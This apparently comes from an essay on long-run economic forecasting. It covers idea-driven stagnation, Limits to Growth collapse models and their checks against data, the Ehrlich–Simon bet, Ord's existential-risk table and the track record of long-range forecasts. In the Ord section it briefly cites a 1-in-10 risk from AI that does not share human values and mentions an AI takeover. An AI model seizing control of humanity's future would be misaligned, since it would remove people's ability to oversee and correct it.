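Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens to incomes if population declines permanently. Living standards then have a ceiling, whereas with a constant population they rise without limit, though at a slowing rate. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only a hundred years of work by today's research workforce.

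In the notation used here, with population shrinking at a rate $\eta$ and income following technology, income per person rises from $y_0$ to at most

$$y^* = y_0\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Jones calculates that if growth starts at 1% and the population shrinks by 1% a year, people would eventually be only 60 to 90% richer than today. In a more optimistic model, where ideas don't get harder to find, they would be 170% richer. He calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", on which living standards stop rising while the population slowly disappears.

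Jones reports that technology covers half the distance to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. For a population shrinking by 1% a year, it gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

In Jones's model, governments can prevent this by paying people to have more children, if they act in time. A society that adopts the best policy while technology still grows by 1% a year, or even 0.25%, returns to rising population and incomes. If it waits until growth is below about 0.1%, the best policy itself leads to the Empty Planet, because an extra person would then add so little to the existing stock of knowledge. With a population shrinking by 1% a year, growth in his model would take about 120 years to fall from 1% to 0.1%, so we have a long time before that happens.

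Jones says his results are not a forecast. Groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population. Women in Israel's ultraorthodox community, for example, have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. The model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, a shrinking population would grow poorer.

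### Earlier forecasts of stagnation

Forecasts of stagnation have a poor record. The economist Alvin Hansen introduced the phrase "secular stagnation" in a speech he prepared for the American Economic Association in 1938. US output had fallen by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933 and then recovered strongly, but the economy had since gone back into recession (Andolfatto 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*). According to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Hansen feared that growth was over because population growth and innovation were exhausted.

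The post-war boom followed, and by the mid-1950s prosperity had made people forget the idea, as the Breakthrough Institute notes in *The Stagnation Illusion*. Hansen was wrong even about population, because Americans soon began to have more children.

But his argument was about demand, as O'Rourke (2015) explains in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*. If firms had too few reasons to invest, unemployment could last a long time. O'Rourke thinks this argument made more sense for Britain between the wars than for the United States. Large government deficits can make up for weak demand, whereas the fade in the ideas equation would continue even with full employment.

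Since 2012 Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has made a case closer to the ideas equation. He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique, because people could invent things such as running water and household appliances only once. In his 2016 book he predicted that typical disposable income in America would "barely grow at all", partly because inequality, weaker education, an ageing population and debt would add to the slowdown. His evidence includes growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. By his figures, it fell from 1.03% a year between 1994 and 2004 to 0.4% a year in the following decade.

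That comparison is weak evidence by itself. If yearly productivity growth varies by 1.5 points, as in the example above, two decades with the same underlying growth would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

### Mokyr's reply

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, thinks economists become pessimistic after recessions and then judge the future by the technology they know. In his chapter in *Secular Stagnation* (2014), he blames a "shortfall of imagination". In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he points out that anyone looking at steam power in Britain in 1775 would have called it nothing new and found its effect minimal. According to Prospect's *Relax, economic pessimists, the sky will not fall*, the Italian economists Patrizio Pagano and Massimo Sbracia think earlier pessimists mostly failed to see how much more would come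 from inventions that already existed.

Mokyr also argues that official statistics miss much of today's progress. Health care, for example, improves in ways that are hard to measure, and its share of the US economy grew from 13.1% in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. This probably explains only a small part of the slowdown. If the statistics understate progress in health care by 3 points a year, its larger share would add only 0.12 points to the error in measured growth, while the slowdown in Gordon's figures is 0.63 points. Other services and free digital products would add to that error.

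Mokyr argues mainly that technology gives science better tools, and science then improves technology. The barometer and the vacuum pump helped make the first steam engines possible, and better microscopes led to the germ theory of disease. Computers and lasers are now doing the same across many fields, so he sees no technological reason for growth to slow down.

All of that is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell even in decades when scientists were getting better microscopes, lasers and much faster computers. To stop that decline, better tools would have to help more than they have so far. Mokyr concedes that nobody knows whether the feedback between science and technology will eventually run into diminishing returns.

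The failed forecasts are also weaker evidence against stagnation than they look. Pessimists made them when the number of researchers was rising or about to rise, so the failures don't show what happens when that number stops rising.

### Could something else keep research growing?

Rich countries can put more of their workers into research, but only up to the kind of ceiling Price described in 1963. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year while the workforce stays the same size, their share of it doubles every 17 years.

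Poorer countries could add many more researchers. Jones thinks the population that matters is that of all countries producing new ideas, which may eventually mean the whole world. Most people live in countries that employ few researchers. If education and research funding there increased the world's number of researchers fivefold, that number could grow 4% a year for another 40 years. By then, though, many of these countries' populations may be shrinking too. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, and China could lose more than half of its people by 2100, according to UN figures in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*.

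I think this route is the strongest reason to doubt that growth will fade before the middle of the century. It relies on other countries catching up with the leading ones, which several have already done, and it needs no new technology. But the world can catch up only once, so this route can only postpone the fade.

Of the ways to avoid stagnation, only machines that do research have no obvious limit. They would only need to keep the total amount of research growing by a few per cent a year, which they could do without causing an explosion in growth.

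### A stagnant world in 2100

If the gradual fall in the example began today and continued uninterrupted, technology would be growing by a little under 0.6% a year by 2100. Income per person would be about 2.3 times today's level, compared with 3.3 times if growth had stayed at 1.6%. The average person would be much richer and much older than today. If population were also shrinking by 0.6% a year, GWP would have stopped growing, although income per person would still be rising slowly.

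Growth of 30% a year or a collapse that halved output would be obvious within a few years, because ordinary booms and recessions are much smaller. Stagnation would be harder to detect, because growth would differ from its steady rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point for decades. Catch-up growth in poorer countries would also hide it, because GWP can rise quickly while progress at the frontier is slowing.

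Even a clear slowdown might be temporary. An article excerpted in New Savanna (2020) describes the recent American experience as a "technological lull". If growth depends on technological revolutions that are large, rare and randomly timed, long stretches of slow growth are normal. Someone living through such a stretch could not tell from the growth figures whether another revolution was coming.

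A slowdown would show up in the research workforce before it showed up in output. Nearly everyone who will begin a research career before 2050 has already been born, so forecasters can estimate the human part of that workforce well in advance. If researchers and the machines that do their work are together increasing by only 1% a year in 2050, and $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.4, then technology growth is heading toward 0.4% a year, even if the economy is still growing at its usual pace.

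## How have forecasts of collapse fared?

An economy that runs short of new ideas slows down but keeps the wealth it already has. People who forecast collapse make a much stronger claim, that output will fall a long way and never recover. Some expect growth to overshoot a physical limit and crash, and their forecasts are old enough to check. Others fear a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that could happen even if the economy is far from any limit.

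*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 1972) contains the most famous forecast of collapse. Members of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book. The team built World3, a computer model of the world, for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people.

### Why a limit could cause a crash

World3 models five stocks, quantities that build up or run down over time: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Deaths reduce the population, and wear reduces capital.

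About a hundred links connect the stocks. People need food, farms need machinery and fertiliser, factories use up resources, and discarded resources become pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives. Many of these links work slowly. It takes about fifteen years before a baby can have children, and some pollutants take twenty years to cause disease. In one simulation, farmers began cutting their use of the pesticide DDT in 1970, but the amount in fish kept rising for 11 years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

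Delays matter more when growth is fast. If a quantity grows at a rate $g$ and people react to conditions $d$ years out of date, the quantity multiplies by $e^{gd}$ before they act. With a twenty-year delay, that factor is 2.2 at 4% growth, 1.5 at 2% and 1.1 at 0.5%. *The Limits to Growth* compares this to driving, where slow reactions are harmless at low speed but disastrous at high speed.

Overshooting a limit need not cause a collapse, because the quantity could fall back to the limit and stay there. The damage lasts if the overshoot lowers the limit. For example, deer without predators can strip the plants from their range and erode the soil, so the land supports fewer deer than before. An economy can also lower its limit by using up nonrenewable resources.

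### One limit after another

The best-known simulation, the standard run, assumes that the world continues to work as it did before 1970. It starts that year with enough resources for 250 years at the current rate of use. But use keeps growing, and at a growth rate $r$ a supply that would last $s$ years at constant use lasts only

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}$$

At 4% growth, 250 years' worth of resources runs out in 60 years. Doubling the supply adds only 16 more.

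In the standard run, growth stops before the resources are gone. As mines become poorer, the economy has to put more of its capital into extracting resources, which leaves less to invest. Eventually new investment can't replace the factories that wear out. Industrial output falls, and farm output falls with it because farming depends on fertiliser and machinery. Population keeps rising for a while, then drops as death rates increase.

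The team then tried to remove the cause of each collapse. These changes begin in 1975, apart from the doubling of resources.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource shortage |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farmers have used all the arable land |
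| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
| All of these, plus perfect birth control | Food, resources and pollution together, before 2100 |

The model avoided collapse only if people deliberately limited growth. In one run, population stopped growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1990, and people also saved resources and controlled pollution. Income per person then settled at about three times the 1970 world average. But when Meadows and colleagues delayed a similar set of policies from 1975 to 2000, food and resources ran short before 2100.

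Collapse looks almost inevitable in the table largely because each technological improvement in the model happens only once, while industry keeps growing exponentially. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter lets output double twice, which takes about 35 years at 4% growth, before pollution is back where it was. In a 2004 version of the model, the team let technology improve by up to 4% a year and also doubled the resources, and the result was a moderate decline rather than a collapse.

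### What did the book predict?

*The Limits to Growth* says that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". Its model was meant to show only how the world would behave in general, much as anyone can predict that a ball thrown upwards will slow, stop and fall without knowing how high it will go. The book also says that the model is valid only until growth stops, because people would change their behaviour once incomes and population began to fall.

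Yet they did forecast that, without major change, growth in population and industry would certainly stop within a century. If the world let things take their course, they thought the most likely result was an "uncontrollable decrease in population and capital". The first claim could come true without the second. Population growth may well stop this century because families are having fewer children, rather than because more people are dying.

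Critics have often accused the book of predicting that resources would run out by 1990. The accusation probably comes from a table in which Meadows and colleagues calculated how long known reserves would last if use kept growing and nobody found any more. Gold would last 9 years, oil 20 and copper 21. With five times the known reserves, they would last 29, 50 and 48 years. Companies have since mined far more copper than the 308 million tons of reserves in that table, and known reserves are now about three times as large. But Meadows and colleagues assumed much larger supplies in the standard run than the known reserves, and the physicist Graham Turner, quoted by The Conversation, notes that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every scenario in the book.

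### Checking the model against data

The team had fitted World3 to data from 1900 to 1970, so later data provide a fair test. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) compared data from 1970 to 2000 with three runs of the model: the standard run, one with comprehensive new technology, and one in which people stabilise population and capital. He used eight variables, including population, birth and death rates, and industrial output per person, and found that the standard run fitted best.

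In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) updated the comparison and again found a good fit. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population declines after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin (2014) pointed out in *Is global collapse imminent?* that predicting a steep fall from 2015 was bold, since that year was less than four months away.

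The steep fall did not happen. Death rates rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, but the pandemic caused the rise, and they have since come down.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared data on ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version. For each variable, the run that fitted best got a point, provided its error was no more than about 20% in the level and 50% in the rate of change. If runs fitted equally well, each got a point. The technology run scored 7, the run with doubled resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilised run 3.

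The two leading runs hardly differ before 2020, but the one with doubled resources ends in collapse and the one with better technology in a softer decline. Both were 5% too low for population and 12% too low for the birth rate. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but that her comparison could not show whether a collapse would follow.

The model looks worse in her results for rates of change. In all four runs, food per person was falling at the end of the comparison, when it was actually rising. The model's death rates were also moving in the wrong direction. The levels still looked close because the model had been fitted to data up to about 1990 and the errors had had little time to build up. The 1960 population forecast also looked accurate for years after its growth rates had gone wrong.

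*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) went further and adjusted the model to fit eight sets of data, mostly covering the past fifty years. Before any adjustment, the average error was 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the run with doubled resources, so the two runs fit the data almost equally well. Adjusting up to 35 of the model's constants reduced the error to 0.272. In the adjusted model, resource shortages cause a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

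They fitted the model and judged it on the same data, so this was not an independent test. Some of the fitted values also make no sense. For example, the share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 102%. The estimated stock of resources, which helps determine what kind of collapse occurs, depended partly on where the search began. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues had already noted in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that the model's figures for resources and lasting pollution are hard to establish from the available data.

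A good fit so far is therefore weak evidence that a collapse is coming. If someone gives a 20% chance to a run that ends in collapse and 80% to one that doesn't, data that are 10% more likely under the first run raise its probability only to about 22%. Only data from after the runs separate can distinguish them. Nebel and colleagues saw no downturn in industrial production by 2023, although its growth had slowed. World output is still growing, more than a third of the way through their window for collapse.

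### Measurement without data

Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He was criticising *World Dynamics* (1971), in which the engineer Jay Forrester described the simpler model that World3 grew out of. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated his equations from data, and that his account of population conflicted with the fall in birth rates as countries grow richer. The model also left out continuing technological progress and the way rising prices encourage people to find substitutes. Different assumptions about such things could turn the model's collapse into lasting growth.

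Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had tested one part of the population equation in isolation. Income, food, crowding and pollution all affected births in the model, and together they lowered birth rates as countries industrialised. Nordhaus's criticism applies less to World3, which explicitly assumes that richer families want fewer children.

The complaint about data applies more widely. For instance, the World3 team had little evidence on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several possible curves and chose one. On that curve, ten times as much pollution has almost no effect, and a hundred times as much has a large one. They defended such guesses by arguing that the general pattern depends on the feedback loops rather than on exact numbers. They also pointed out that politicians already rely on unwritten, unchecked guesses about the future.

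The second defence is good, but the first does not answer Nordhaus, because continuing technological progress and responses to prices are also feedbacks. Adding them changes the model's structure, and the 2004 technology run shows how much the outcome can depend on that structure.

### Ehrlich's famine and Simon's bet

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made a much more definite forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968): "In the 1970s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death." Famines in that decade killed a few million people. Naudé (2023) reports in *Melancholy Hues* that the famine death rate fell about a hundredfold between the 1960s and the 2010s. China's great famine, which lasted into the early 1960s, makes the starting figure unusually high, but deaths in later decades were still far below what Ehrlich expected.

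Farmers avoided the disaster largely with technology that existed when he wrote. Chemists had learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air before the First World War, and by 2008 it was helping to feed almost half the world's people. High-yielding varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading. The economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations find ways to get more food from the same land.

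Julian Simon, an economist who shared Boserup's view, offered in 1980 to bet on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought an imaginary $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

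Simon was lucky with his dates, because metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of oil shocks and inflation. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated in *Luck or skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won more often than not if the bet had started in other years of the past century. Simon would do better if metal prices were measured against wages instead of other prices, because wages usually rise faster than prices.

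A ten-year bet on five metals is weak evidence about scarcity. If their combined price had no trend but moved randomly, with a standard deviation of 20% a year, a fall as large as the one Simon won on would happen about 9% of the time. Growing scarcity that raised prices by 1% a year would add only about 10% over the decade, which random movements could easily hide. Even a large rise in metal prices would have fallen far short of a collapse.

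### What past societies show

Societies have collapsed for many reasons other than shortages. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of social and political complexity. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and rules. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Rome paid for its early growth with plunder from the places it conquered. Once conquest stopped bringing in enough plunder, Rome had to raise taxes and put less silver in its coins to defend its long borders. Eventually a shock that it would once have survived broke up the western empire.

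Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. His *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys collapses over about five thousand years. He argues that rulers who took ever more from their subjects left their states corrupt and divided, and so less able to withstand war, drought or disease. Ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be much worse, because the world's economies depend on one another, few people could feed themselves, and some states have nuclear weapons.

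Kemp also worked with the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others on a 2023 study of 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Under Gott's rule, by contrast, the risk falls as a thing gets older.

None of these cases was a collapse by the definition used here, because growth continued elsewhere or the region later recovered. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the population recovered within about two centuries. Naudé calls a future collapse inevitable but hopes that it could prepare the way for renewed growth, so he too means something less permanent. States have often failed, but we can't calculate from their history how often a connected world economy would fail, because there has only ever been one.

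### The missing extinctions

Human extinction is also difficult to forecast because no one could have survived to record it. If a thousand planets each had a 1% chance of extinction per century and another thousand each had a 0.01% chance, about 134 of the dangerous planets and 980 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after 200 centuries. All the survivors would have a history without extinction, however dangerous their planet was.

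Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. If they can, they should think they are probably on a safe planet, because 88% of the surviving planets are safe. If they can't, they need evidence that does not depend on their being alive. For example, craters on the Moon show how often asteroids strike this part of the solar system, and fossils show how long other species have lasted.

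In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate its risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century. They also examined how much survivorship bias could distort this figure and found no sign that the true risk was much higher.

The problem is smaller for a collapse that leaves survivors, because they could find the ruins. Archaeologists have found no earlier industrial civilisation. But neither kind of evidence covers nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which did not exist before the twentieth century.

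### How Ord reaches one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery. He considers each danger separately.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
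| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

If the dangers are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, close to his rounded total. The figure for natural risks comes from fossils, craters and the long survival of our species, while those for nuclear war and climate change rely on arguments that even terrible outcomes would probably leave enough people to rebuild.

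The larger estimates rest mostly on judgement. Ord explains his figure for AI as the product of two guesses: a roughly even chance that AI surpasses human abilities within the century, and a one in five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Superforecasters in a later tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%.

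Ord's total also differs from the probability of an economic collapse. An AI takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even if machines kept output growing, but losing half the world's output for two centuries would not count if people eventually recovered.

### Crash or slow down?

Climate change and other environmental damage together make up only a little over 1% of Ord's total. Most of the danger he sees comes from new technologies and would exist even if the economy were far from any physical limit.

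A limit causes a crash only under particular conditions. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1974 that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resources cannot rise far above its level at the time (cited in Kümmel, 2024, *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*). Efficiency has kept improving since then, and Murphy's energy limits are centuries away. In 1992, Nordhaus estimated that limited resources and environmental damage would slow growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. A slowdown that small would be hard to distinguish from the gradual decline in growth that the ideas equation predicts.

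Prices also give early warning of some limits. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so firms use less and look for more. But most people who emit carbon dioxide pay little or nothing for the damage. The gas stays in the air for centuries, and much of the harm comes decades after the emissions. Kümmel thinks climate change has already proved *The Limits to Growth* right. Climate change does have the delays that make overshoot possible, so it is a more plausible cause of collapse than any shortage of metals. To cause one, though, it would have to damage the economy far faster than people could adapt or cut emissions.

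The world also has more time to react than it did in 1972. Population was then growing by about 2% a year, so it would have grown by about 50% during a twenty-year delay in responding. At today's 0.8%, it would grow by about 17%. Overshoot is still possible, but limits alone give much better reason to expect a slowdown than a collapse. Jørgen Randers, one of the original World3 team, made a new forecast with a different model in 2012. As Herrington describes it, world output stagnates around the middle of this century and then declines without collapsing.

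## How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

Famous failures such as von Foerster's date and Ehrlich's famines can't show how often forecasts made decades ahead are wrong, because both skeptics and defenders of long-range forecasting can pick examples that support their view. A fair test needs a large collection of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for such tests for Open Philanthropy, whose grants often depend on judgements about the distant future. He looked for forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead and found a few studies that had scored large collections, but all had serious flaws. He considered scoring other old forecasts himself but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort. He then paid for a follow-up to one of the more transparent studies, by the same researchers and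 on long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another forecast from that year was for a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

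Even forecasts that look precise can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 among those precise enough to judge, but whether it was right depends on which cars are counted. New cars averaged about 28 that year, while all the cars on the road averaged about 22. Other forecasts are clear but hard to check. According to a 1980 forecast, 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found had no figures for that exact year.

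Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed to be 50% sure of each forecast, but a poor one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure.

Finally, it is hard to know which forecasts were difficult. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast rise was about 25% too high. To judge a forecast, we need to compare it with what a simple rule would have predicted, such as no change or a continued trend. Few of the studies Muehlhauser found allowed this comparison.

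### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that come with probabilities are easier to judge. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If someone gives an event the probability $f$, the score is

$$(f - x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A person who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81. Answering 50% to every question always gives 0.25.

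Suppose ten countries might build a nuclear weapon, and one of them does. Three people forecast the chance for each country, and we average each person's scores over the ten countries.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the country that builds one | Chance given to each of the others | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Clara | 60% | 5% | 0.018 |

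Ben is perfectly calibrated, but he can't tell anyone which country to watch. Clara scores far better because she can tell the countries apart.

Overconfidence can greatly worsen a Brier score. *The Year 2000*, a celebrated 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was right about 45% of the time, according to a 2002 assessment. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener wrote as if they were 90 to 95% sure. If they had put 90% on every forecast, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on everything. Putting 45% on every forecast would have scored just under 0.25.

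### New nuclear powers and new borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for asking experts to put probabilities on political events and then scoring their forecasts. Most of his early questions looked up to five years ahead, but he also asked a few people about the next 25 years. The 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports their scores.

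Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, since nobody could have named the American president 25 years ahead. Some slow-changing things are easy to forecast, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

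They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the change actually happened. The second rule has an unfair advantage because it uses a share that nobody knew in advance.

| Average Brier score | No change | Same probability for all | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
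| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell over longer periods, but the forecasters still beat both rules at 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

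One forecaster's notes from 1997 show what specialists knew about the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states could build a bomb, the forecaster wrote, but strong pressures held most of them back. The likely exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

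Those three countries were the only ones that changed, so the result depends on very few events. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and the 1988 question was only whether it would openly declare itself a nuclear power. People answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their study is good evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show how many.

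They also checked whether people understood how risk adds up over time. If the chance of an event is $p$ in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

A 1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a century. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25, if the risk stays the same. The forecasters did raise their estimates for longer periods, but usually by too little. This mistake matters more as the period gets longer, so even a good short-range estimate can lead to a poor estimate for a century.

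### What science fiction writers and futurists got right

Technology forecasts have a longer history, though almost none come with probabilities. Karnofsky wanted to know how accurate reasonably thoughtful people had been, without choosing those who became famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to check Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, for predictions about technology and its effects, and paid people to score them. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

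We can also use Arb's counts to separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. The table leaves out 69 predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology can do | Effects on economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
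| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse. Only one of his 17 hardest predictions with a clear result was right, and his easier successes included the prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

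Karnofsky calls the three writers collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless. He adds that forecasts about advanced AI involve far more work than the writers' casual remarks did, so they deserve to be taken at least as seriously. He has an interest in that conclusion, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century. The scoring was also generous. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each of these the average time span of its author's dated predictions. Counting the ambiguous predictions as wrong lowers the combined share of correct ones from 44% to 37%.

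All three writers were more accurate about what technology could do than about its effects. About half of their combined predictions about capabilities were right, compared with about a third of those about effects. The two groups of predictions may not have been equally hard, but the gap matters for forecasts of an economic explosion. Such a forecast might predict that machines will be able to do most jobs, which is a claim about capabilities, but it must also predict effects, such as output growing by 30% a year.

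The programmer Dan Luu reached a harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked predictions old enough to judge. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Most of the others were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due.

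These percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy in an article that cited a list on Wikipedia, and Luu got his 7% from the same list. Other assessors judged about half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 to be at least roughly true, but they judged almost three times as many of his 1999 predictions for 2019 to be false as true. We therefore learn little from a single hit rate unless we can read the predictions behind it.

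Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. Most of the futurists saw something growing exponentially and assumed the growth would continue. Dixon saw phone lines getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler strongly implied that economic output would keep doubling every fifteen years for at least seventy years, shortly before growth slowed in the rich countries. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The actual annual gain at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

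According to Luu, the people who did well knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. But he chose these people from memory, and forecasters who turned out to be right are easier to remember. The economist Bryan Caplan, who argued with Hanson about the atoms limit, had a perfect record, mainly because he made very cautious predictions and bet against people who made wild ones.

### Why population forecasts did better

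The United Nations has made some of the most successful long-range forecasts. In 1958 it projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, about 2% above the actual 6.17 billion. Its 1968 projection for 2000 was worse, at 6.49 billion, or 5% too high. In 1980 it projected about 8.2 billion people for 2025, within 1% of the actual number.

The forecasts for 2000 are less impressive given that simply extending the growth rate of the 1950s would have produced a population only about 4% too high. The forecast for 2025 was a much harder test, because growth slowed so much. Extending the growth rate of 1980 would have given nearly 10 billion people.

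The UN's demographers did better because they counted people of each age separately. In 1980 they already had a rough count of the people who would be 45 or older in 2025 if they survived. They also knew how many girls would reach childbearing age before the mid-1990s. They had to guess how many children these women would have, but birth rates usually change slowly, over decades.

Errors also cancel out in a world total, because overestimates of births in some countries offset underestimates in others. In 2000 a US National Research Council panel found that UN projections for individual countries had been wrong by about 17% on average after thirty years.

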